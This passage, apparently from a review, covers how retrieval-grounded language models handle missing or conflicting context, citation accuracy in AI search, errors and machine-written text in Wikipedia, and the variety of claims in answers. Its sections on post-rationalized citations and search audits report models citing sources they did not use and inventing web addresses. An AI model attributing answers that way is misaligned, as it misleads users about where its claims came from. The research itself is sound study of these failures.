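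The models also answered a surprising 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. For others, the models combined information from the text with what they already knew. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's cast but not their television roles, so the model had to know the role already.

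A system that declines whenever the text is insufficient would lose all these right answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict whether an answer was invented, and declined when the risk was too high. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of right answers rose by 2 to 10%. This method suits a general assistant. A developer who promises a source for every claim has to accept losing all the right answers that come from memory, because they have no source.

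Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well. Joren and colleagues added examples of that reply to an open model's training data, and the model still invented answers more often than it declined. How readily a model declines also varies greatly with its training. Khan and Bhuyan tested four models built on the same base, giving each the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages did not contain enough information. The models declined between 15% and 52% of the questions.

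In Artificial Analysis' recall test, some models from late 2026 declined to answer far more readily when relying on memory. The test did not show whether they would be misled by a passage that only seems to answer the question.

### Misread passages

Even with sufficient context, the models that Joren and colleagues tested gave some wrong answers, and they usually answered wrongly more often than they declined to answer. Some errors occurred because the model failed to combine two facts or do a sum. Sometimes the source and the answer key disagreed, so the model may have read the source correctly. The researchers could find no clear cause for many of the errors.

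Shared names can cause errors even when the model copies the supplied passage word for word. If a question is about one Mia and the passage describes another, the passage looks sufficient but the answer is wrong. Models also get dates wrong. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) describes a reply in which the small model BART dated *Jane Eyre* to 1891, although the novel came out in 1847. About 9% of the replies that the researchers examined had a wrong date, place or similar detail.

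The wrong date alone doesn't show whether BART misread a passage or recalled the date incorrectly from its training. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know what the model would have answered without the text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates from Wikipedia. They asked each question with no document, then with a relevant document, and then with versions of the document in which they had altered the answer.

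One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The correct year is 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. Given a document altered to read 1987, it answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its answer from memory. A language model predicts each token from the text and its weights together, with no separate step for copying a fact out of the text, so 1977 could be a blend of the two, though the experiment can't prove this.

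Extra passages make such errors more likely. When Wu and colleagues supplied four similar documents alongside the original, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more answers that matched neither memory nor the document. In the 2021 experiment with BART, error rates also rose with the number of passages. Passages that resemble the right one contain other names and dates that fit the question, so the model has more chances to pick a wrong one.

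### When memory and text disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when the supplied text and the model's memory give different answers. The ClashEval results include cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, as well as the reverse.

| | Only the document was right: followed it | Only the document was right: kept to memory | Only the document was right: gave another answer | Only memory was right: followed the false document |
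|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% | 52.9% |

When given an accurate document, these models seldom kept a false answer from memory. Answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory were about as common, except in Llama 3, where they were four times as common. More often, the models replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one from the document.

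The model kept its answer from memory more often when it was confident of that answer and when the document departed further from it. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that figure, and to 45 mg when an altered document gave that one, but it went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This protects users from gross misprints. With an accurate encyclopedia it could do harm, because a model that is confidently wrong may reject a true fact as implausible.

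### Why no fixed rule works

No single instruction, whether to trust the text or to trust memory, can correctly settle every conflict between the two. Suppose a passage dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1831 and the model's memory has the correct year, 1813. Trusting the text then gives the wrong answer. If the two dates are swapped, trusting memory gives the wrong answer. In both cases the system can detect only that the dates differ, so a rule based on that alone must get one of them wrong.

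Even if an encyclopedia had no errors, a model that always trusted the retrieved text would still make mistakes, because the search can return an accurate passage about the wrong thing. On PopQA, GPT-3 scored 34% from memory alone and 41% when it always received a paragraph. It would have scored 51% if it had used the better of the two for each question.

The PopQA researchers partly solved this with a system that searched only when the subject's Wikipedia page had few views, and relied on the model alone for popular subjects. They set the cut-off separately for each kind of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own notes, answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

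Whether the model should rely on the passage or its memory also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a company's travel policy allows wants the rule in the policy, even if the model remembers a different one. Someone who asks for the boiling point of a solvent wants the true figure, even if the passage is wrong. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) presents a method based on this difference, called intent-guided decoding, which works while the model is generating the answer and needs no retraining.

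The program computes the probability of each possible next token v three times. One calculation uses the user's ordinary prompt, one tells the model to follow the passage, and one leaves the passage out. It combines them as

p(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_text(v) ÷ p_memory(v)]^λ

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. A positive λ moves the answer towards the text and a negative λ moves it towards memory. With λ at zero, the ordinary prompt decides.

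In the example of the misprinted passage, with each year treated as one token, the ordinary prompt might give 1813 a probability of 0.4 and 1831 a probability of 0.6. With the instruction to follow the passage, these probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.9, and without the passage, 0.8 and 0.2. If λ is −0.5, the score for 1813 is 0.4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.8)^−0.5 = 1.13, and the score for 1831 is 0.6 × (0.9 ÷ 0.2)^−0.5 = 0.28. After rescaling, 1813 has a probability of about 0.80. If λ is +0.5, the same calculation gives 1831 a probability of about 0.90.

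The program sets λ separately for each token and keeps it near zero while the passage and the model's memory agree. When they disagree, it first sets λ according to whether the user asked it to follow the passage strictly or to get the true answer. It then adjusts λ for the model's confidence with and without the passage, and for how well the passage supports the answer or how consistently the model gives the same answer from memory. A separate filter replaces the whole answer with the one from memory when memory strongly supports it and the results from the ordinary prompt don't count against it.

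Jin and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One test set, NQ-Swap, pairs each question with a passage that has a wrong answer in place of the right one. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of these questions correctly with no passage, but only 42.0% with the misleading passage, even though the prompt warned that the text might be wrong. Intent-guided decoding raised the score with the passage to 77.0%.

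When told to follow the passage strictly, the same model gave the passage's answer only 63.0% of the time, and intent-guided decoding raised that to 81.0%. ClashEval found far less resistance to documents, but there the model's own answer was wrong, while in NQ-Swap the model could usually answer correctly from memory. Memory seems to override a text mainly where the memory is strong.

The method makes answers worse when the passages are accurate. On SQuAD, with the instruction to seek the truth, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 94.2% to 87.8% because the method sometimes steered the model away from a correct passage. The method also can't recover a fact that the model never stored. It needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens under several prompts, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot couldn't add it. The tests covered only short answers.

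### Training replies that ignored the source

Some models learned from people whose replies went beyond the text they were given. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of dialogues used to train many early grounded chatbots. Two linguists compared 200 replies with the Wikipedia text that the writers had drawn on. They found no support for 19.7% of the replies and only partial support for another 42.3%, so 62% were not fully supported. Crowdworkers judged 4,000 replies, and 74.4% of those were not fully supported.

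Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the text didn't support, even if it was true, so their figures don't mean that most of the replies contained invented facts. About half of the unsupported material was opinion, feeling or personal experience. A person can say "I love Gouda" without a source, but a model that imitates such replies learns to add things that aren't in the text, and it can't distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones.

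Of three models trained on the dialogues, two added unsupported material more often than people had. GPT-2 did so in 81.2% of its replies and a BART-based model in 68.5%. A third model, trained with extra signals that favoured objective and supported sentences, did so in 36.0%. But 42.0% of its replies were supported and didn't fit the conversation, mostly because the model copied large pieces of the text regardless of what the other person had said.

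Current assistants are trained on much larger and different datasets, so the percentages are weak evidence about them. The findings help explain why the first grounded chatbots kept inventing facts even when they were given the right sentence.

### Citations attached after the answer

A model can settle on an answer first and look for a citation afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One of its documents states this, and another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a document containing "Berlin", it may cite either. A citation to the first would support the claim, even though the model did not use that document to answer, while a citation to the second would not support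 it.

Some systems, including RARR, are designed to write first and then search for evidence. Surprisingly, models also write first and find support afterward even when they receive the passages in advance. Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalized in this way.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. The model first answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of these sentences into a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite, and ran the model again. If the model cites the passage it used, it should still cite the original passage, which remains available.

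When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

On three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, the planted words drew between 9% and 15% of the citations to the altered passage, and on a set that used web pages, they drew 3%. Without the planted words, the model almost never cited that passage for the same claim. Khan and Bhuyan also showed that one variant of the test can badly inflate the figure. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, the passage appeared among the citations 79% to 90% of the time, but it appeared every time without the planted words. The lower rates are therefore safer to rely on, at least for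 this model.

Three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model, including Search-R1, did no better. Their training rewarded right answers regardless of citations. The experiment would probably have detected a large improvement but missed a change of a few percentage points.

Invented facts probably survive because models match words and names. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal signals from one run into the other, and checked whether the model still added a citation. The result depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The signals where the model produced the answer mattered less than they had expected.

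Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with hardly any effect on whether the answers were right. Answering and citing therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model. Nobody has shown whether the same holds in the much larger models of late 2026.

A post-rationalized citation does no harm to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. But because such citations occur, a citation is poor evidence that the model consulted the source.

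### Audits of AI search

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and had people compare the answers with the cited pages. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

One answer cited a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. But on that page, NASA reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm such a planet for the first time. Because the link was real and the subject was right, only a reader who opened the page would have noticed the error.

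The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a narrower ability, identifying where a text came from. As Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025, the centre gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search would have found each article in its first three results. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, and eWeek's *Musk’s Grok 3 ‘94% Inaccurate’* (2025) gives error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools rarely declined to answer, and some invented web addresses.

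Products that spend longer on research still had this problem in late 2025. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many pages before writing a report, and found that 40% to 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the system.

By 2026, models had mostly stopped citing sources that don't exist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on biomedical research questions. Nearly all of the papers they cited were real, although GLM-5.1 still made up some references. Of the real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second AI judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper.

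The most widely read citations are probably those in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit by the AI company Oumi for *The New York Times*. Of 1,609 overviews that Gemini 3 wrote in answer to SimpleQA questions, 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% both contained it and cited text that supported every claim.

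Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also compared each claim only with the text fragments the overviews linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail. Webb reports that fully supported right answers fell from 52% to 38% when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, but that comparison used only 158 questions.

A later audit used questions closer to those people ask. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?*. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the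 child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Overviews also cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same overviews against physician-written criteria. They found no relation between an overview's medical accuracy and how well its citations supported it.

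## What if the encyclopedia is wrong, thin or out of date?

Even a grounded system that always finds the best passage in the encyclopedia and repeats it exactly will reproduce the encyclopedia's mistakes, each with a citation that appears to confirm it. It will also have no answer where the encyclopedia has no article.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Nobody can check all of Wikipedia against the world, but a program can check it against itself. When two articles give different dates for one event, at least one of them is wrong. The Stanford group behind WikiChat measured how often this happens. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, call a fact f inconsistent if

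there is some text E in Wikipedia such that E refutes f

A search for contradictions has to continue past the first passage that supports a claim, where ordinary fact-checking can stop. For example, one Wikipedia article gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault, and a checker that stopped there would pass the claim. But a table in another article gives a date 23 years earlier, the year he was born.

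The researchers built an agent called CLAIRE to do the searching. It looks for passages relevant to a fact, reads them, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. It also works out whether two passages are about the same person or different people with the same name. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, from 0 to 1, and people make the final decision.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% (plus or minus 1.7 points at 99% confidence). Across the whole encyclopedia, that would be between 38 million and 122 million facts. The researchers treat the estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

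To classify the contradictions, the researchers collected 331 more from a list of 50,000 important articles that volunteers actively maintain. Numerical contradictions made up 54.7%, and in more than two fifths of those the figures differed by a single unit, often a year. In a larger discrepancy, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which makes him 34. Another 10.6% of the contradictions came from different definitions of a term, so both statements may be defensible.

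The 331 contradictions came from 89,300 facts, or about 0.4%. Either these well-maintained articles contain far fewer contradictions than average, or the simpler program that made the first selection missed most of them.

The differences between subjects are also uncertain. Semnani and colleagues give rates from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3% because even the lowest is above it. In their appendix, they describe the same figures as the distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims", so it is safer to conclude only that history is among the worst subjects and mathematics among the better ones.

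### What contradictions do to answers and scores

A contradiction doesn't reveal which statement is false. If half of the contradicted facts are false, contradictions alone imply that about 1.65% of Wikipedia's facts are wrong. For an answer that repeats ten such facts, each independent of the others, the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.9835¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. The calculation leaves out every error that no other article contradicts. It also treats all facts as equally likely to come up, whereas people ask more about popular subjects, whose articles may be better.

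Contradictions within Wikipedia also affect tests that use it to decide which answers are correct, because a program can lose a point for finding text that contradicts the expected answer. FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking programs, labels a claim "supported" if Wikipedia backs it. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia text contradicts 7.3% of the claims with that label. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have unique answers within Wikipedia, the figure was 4.0%.

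Factual precision has the same weakness. WikiChat's best overall score was 97.3%, so 2.7% of its claims were unsupported. That is smaller than the share of Wikipedia's facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia. When two systems score above 97%, the difference between them may depend partly on which article the judge saw.

A developer can reduce the harm by retrieving several articles and having the model report any disagreement. Current programs can't settle such disagreements reliably, since 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags were false alarms.

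### Missing articles and late updates

Wikipedia summarises independent secondary sources, as Truong (2026) explains in *IA et faux médias*, and doesn't produce its own information. Its editors therefore can't properly cover a subject that nobody else has written about, and must wait for reports of a new event before describing it.

A grounded system that searches a stored copy of the encyclopedia adds further delay. If a developer downloads Wikipedia every 30 days, an update that editors make the day after an election may not reach users until a month later. Many research systems never refresh their copy.

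With a stored copy, most short-lived errors never reach users, but a few last longer than they did on Wikipedia. If an error lasts three days in the live article, a monthly download has a one in ten chance of including it. If it does, the error stays in the system for 30 days, ten times as long, so the average exposure is still three days.

Smaller language editions have larger gaps. The Vietnamese Wikipedia is the sixteenth largest, yet its 1.3 million articles are less than a fifth of the English total. An edition's article count can also exaggerate its coverage. The edition in Volapük, a constructed language, has almost 59,000 articles, although it had only 186 contributors in July 2014. It is best known for raising questions about bots, programs that can create short articles in bulk.

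A developer who finds a local-language edition too thin can have the model search the English one and translate. That gives the model more to read, but the English article may contain different facts. Semnani and colleagues left contradictions between language editions for later work.

### Fresh news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model answers from English sources. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News stories. The stories came from the BBC's services for the United States and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and readers of Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five possible answers, and the chatbots could search the web.

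Overall accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the questions. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's test without the multiple-choice options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

The chatbots answered 79.3% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The other four non-English services came within 2.4 points of the English result, so the drop was specific to Hindi. Because the models also write fluent Hindi, Suzgun and colleagues mainly blame the search.

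In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12%. The search ranked an English source higher, so the model based its answer on that source.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The BBC's Hindi service also runs more local stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every language. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have caused English pages to rank higher in the results.

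Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the source | 8.2% |
| The model attached the fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
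| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

The search accounts for the top two rows, or 71.5% of the errors. The three sorting models sorted only 54.5% of the cases the same way, so the exact shares are uncertain, but misreading was clearly a minor cause. Better coverage and search would probably have helped these chatbots more than better reading.

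In this test, an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the BBC. For the length of the border between India and Bangladesh, the BBC article gave 2,500 miles, while the usual figure of 4,096 km matched a different option. A chatbot that took the usual figure from a reference work was marked wrong. The researchers found few questions this ambiguous, but the 32.7% in the table probably includes some true answers.

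Accurate sources also helped much less when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered 100 of the English questions to add a false premise. One asked what share of a policy programme the White House had begun or completed according to the Heritage Foundation, but the figure in the BBC story came from a different organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored from 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

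The figures are for February 2026. All of the companies have since released newer models, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that search engine updates can also change the results. The figures also come from a favourable case, because BBC stories are easy to find on the web.

### When machine-written text enters Wikipedia

Some Wikipedia text now comes from language models, although grounding in Wikipedia relies on its text coming from elsewhere. Suppose a model invents a founding date for a village church and someone pastes the sentence into the village's article. A grounded system retrieves the article and repeats the date. A checker that uses Wikipedia as its source then marks the claim as supported, and a journalist who trusts the answer may print it. A Wikipedia editor can then cite the newspaper for the invented date.

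In 2002 a bot turned census data into short Wikipedia articles about American towns. It could only repeat what was in the census, but a language model writing such articles can add claims that no source contains.

Two estimates put the machine-written share of new English Wikipedia articles at about one in twenty. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that about 5% of some 3,000 articles created in August 2024 were machine-written. They used two detectors, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that a detector had flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from its courses, or 5.8%.

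The second detector seems to give few false alarms. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), it flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Neither estimate covers all Wikipedia text, where the share is probably much lower because most articles are older than ChatGPT.

Machine-written text can be accurate, but its citations are often useless. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match specific claims to specific sources. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which a model wrote some of the paragraphs. The German and French sources were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

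Machine text also reaches Wikipedia indirectly, when a human editor cites a machine-written website. Truong reports that the French technology publication *Next* had identified 1,000 French-language news sites of this kind by January 2025 and almost 20,000 by November 2026. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 of these sites. Truong notes that probably nobody has checked what the sites publish, so a citation to one is no evidence that a claim is right, though some of the cited claims may be true.

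Deliberate tampering is a further risk, because chatbots pick up new edits quickly and even obscure articles have become targets, as Wiki Education reports.

### The rule against model-written articles

The English Wikipedia's volunteers accepted a ban on writing articles with language models on 20 March 2026, after reports of problems with the models had overwhelmed editors for months, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that their text often breaks the site's core content policies.

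The guideline allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they follow separate guidance.

An earlier guideline from November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), covered only new articles written from scratch. The new one also covers additions to existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and the great majority supported it.

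The site's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, took a similar position in June 2026. He told the news agency AFP that invented facts had become less common with newer models but were still "very, very bad". *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales ruled out direct editing by AI because he doesn't consider it reliable enough. He did think AI agents could be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

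The rule should reduce how much model-written text well-meaning editors add, but it is hard to enforce. Under the guideline, style alone doesn't justify sanctions against an editor, because some people write like language models. A high detector score isn't enough for immediate deletion either, as 林 points out. Since September 2026 the editing software has shown a warning to people who paste text with hidden traces of a chatbot, but retyping the text avoids the warning. The ban covers only the English edition, so other editions need their own rules.

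### How fast editors correct errors

Anyone who spots a mistake in Wikipedia can correct it immediately, but readers of Grokipedia can only suggest a change. This is the best reason to expect that Wikipedia's errors won't simply accumulate. Semnani and colleagues found some evidence for this when they checked an earlier collection of contradictions that editors had tagged in articles. Many no longer existed.

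Wikipedia's editors remove some kinds of error faster than others. A program called ClueBot NG has used machine learning to detect vandalism since 2010. Since August 2025, administrators have been allowed to quickly delete articles that a language model clearly wrote. Editors discuss less clear cases first, and the article can stay up for a week while they do.

Plausible errors are harder to find. A reader of the Niemeyer article has no reason to doubt Costa's age unless they open a second article and do a subtraction. In the Stanford study, eight experienced editors spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE's help and half an hour on another article without it. They found 64.7% more with CLAIRE. The researchers already knew of several contradictions in these articles, so the gain on an ordinary article may be different. Still, the result suggests that much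 of the delay lies in finding errors, and that language models can help find them even if they don't write the articles.

The speed of correction determines how many errors Wikipedia contains at any time. If the rates are steady,

number of errors present = errors added per day × average days until correction

If people add 1,000 errors a day and each lasts 30 days on average, 30,000 are present at any moment. Language models can increase both numbers. They make plausible text easy to produce and errors harder to notice because, as Ross pointed out, editors used to judge an unfamiliar contributor partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Nobody has measured how long plausible errors last on average well enough to show whether editors are keeping up.

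One discouraging sign is the growing number of machine-written French sites that Wikipedia articles are known to cite. In 2025 *Next* gave Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800, and the editors who checked it found no false positives. A year later the number was 2,187, partly because *Next* had identified more sites, but Truong reports that people add such sources to articles every day.

Correction also depends on people reading the articles. Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8%, while traffic from AI companies' bots has grown. Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster", and the site relies on donations instead of advertising. The Wikimedia Foundation attributes the fall to both generative AI and social media.

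Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, points out that AI companies draw heavily on Wikipedia without always bringing it readers, contributors or income in return. A fall in readers doesn't prove a fall in editors, since most readers never edit. But someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot hasn't opened the article it came from, and is less likely to correct it.

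## Does grounding widen or narrow the claims and views in an answer?

A correct answer can still cover only a small part of a topic. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession. For physicists, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list and chose Einstein most often. For other professions, the ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding lists.

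Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world across a set of answers. Grounding could raise or lower it. Suppose four people ask a model about the Berlin Wall. From parametric memory, the model might give each person five claims, with 12 distinct claims across the four answers. If it reads the same encyclopedia article each time, it might give everyone the same eight claims, so each person would get more claims even though the total number of distinct claims would fall from 12 to eight.

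### How to count distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured the variety of claims across many answers. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, the newest being GPT-5, on 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as universal basic income, and the rest concerned people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every model received 200 requests based on real users' chats, once without a source and once with retrieved text. This produced about 1.7 million answers, which the researchers processed in three steps:

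1. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 69.5 million separate claims.
2. A program compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones. If another model judged that two claims entailed each other, meaning that neither could be true without the other, the program put them in the same cluster. A claim with no match started a new cluster.
3. The program counted the claims in each cluster and calculated a diversity score.

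Testing for entailment avoids a weakness of similarity scores, which can be high even when two texts contradict each other. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

The score, called Hill–Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species. If p_i is the share of all claims that fall in cluster i, then

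D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The part in brackets is the entropy, which is higher when the claims are spread more evenly over more clusters. If a set of answers contains four equally common claims, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and D is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94

and D is e^0.94, or about 2.6. There are still four distinct claims, but because one dominates, the variety is only that of 2.6 equally common claims. The score is also easier to interpret than entropy. Going from four equally common claims to eight doubles D, but raises the entropy only from 1.39 to 2.08.

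A varied source needs a larger sample than a repetitive one, because many of its claims are rare. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

coverage = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × [(n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of clusters with exactly one claim and f₂ the number with exactly two. A sample of 100 claims with f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10 has a coverage of about 80%, so roughly one in five further claims would belong to a new cluster. To compare models fairly on a topic, the researchers cut every model's sample to the lowest coverage any model reached.

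In a check of the clustering, about 14% of similar claims left outside a cluster belonged in it, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The scores also don't depend on whether claims are true, so an invented fact counts as much toward variety as a real one.

### Retrieval against plain web search

For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same method to the text of the top 20 Google results on each topic. They also used those pages as the source for retrieval.

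| Source of the claims | Estimated diversity score |
|---|---|
| Models without a source | 1,055 |
| Models with retrieved text | 1,794 |
| The web pages themselves | 2,366 |

Retrieval raised the score by 70%, with a small margin of error. The web pages' lead is much less certain. They scored 1,311 points higher than models without a source, plus or minus 1,284, so their smaller lead over models with retrieval could be due to chance. However, nearly all the models scored below web search, and its true score is probably higher than measured because 20 pages were too few to capture all the variety on the web.

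A likely reason for the remaining gap is that the models received at most 1,000 tokens of retrieved text per request, a small part of the 20 pages. Someone who reads all the pages sees more but has to read far more text.

Small models scored higher for variety than large ones, about 1,643 against 1,223. Wright and colleagues suggest using small models where variety matters. That advice is risky if the answers also need to be accurate, because small models store fewer facts and some of their extra variety may come from invented claims.

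Newer models did better in three of the four families, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. The study included no models from 2026, so its figures may understate the variety that current models produce from memory.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, found that ordinary retrieval from the open web mostly reduced variety. They gave each of 100 requests about political and social issues to four models, ten times per model, and measured what share of the claims in each set of ten answers did not repeat another claim.

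| Distinct claims | No source | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with passages shuffled | DIVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.6% | 39.4% | 43.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 75.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.0% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 79.3% |

The two studies used different measures. Hu and colleagues report a share, which can fall when answers get longer even if the number of distinct claims rises. They also matched claims by similarity, which can count a claim and its opposite as the same claim.

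The way the systems chose passages probably matters more. Repeating an identical request tends to retrieve the same passages, so the ten answers draw on the same material. Wright and colleagues varied the wording of their requests and shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that different requests would use different text. In the study by Hu and colleagues, shuffling alone restored part of the lost variety for three models. Qwen3-235B's answers were already more varied with a source than without one, and shuffling increased their variety further.

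Real users phrase their questions in different ways, as in Wright and colleagues' test, but a typical system always takes the top-ranked passages. The 70% gain is therefore best read as what retrieval can achieve when a developer designs it for variety.

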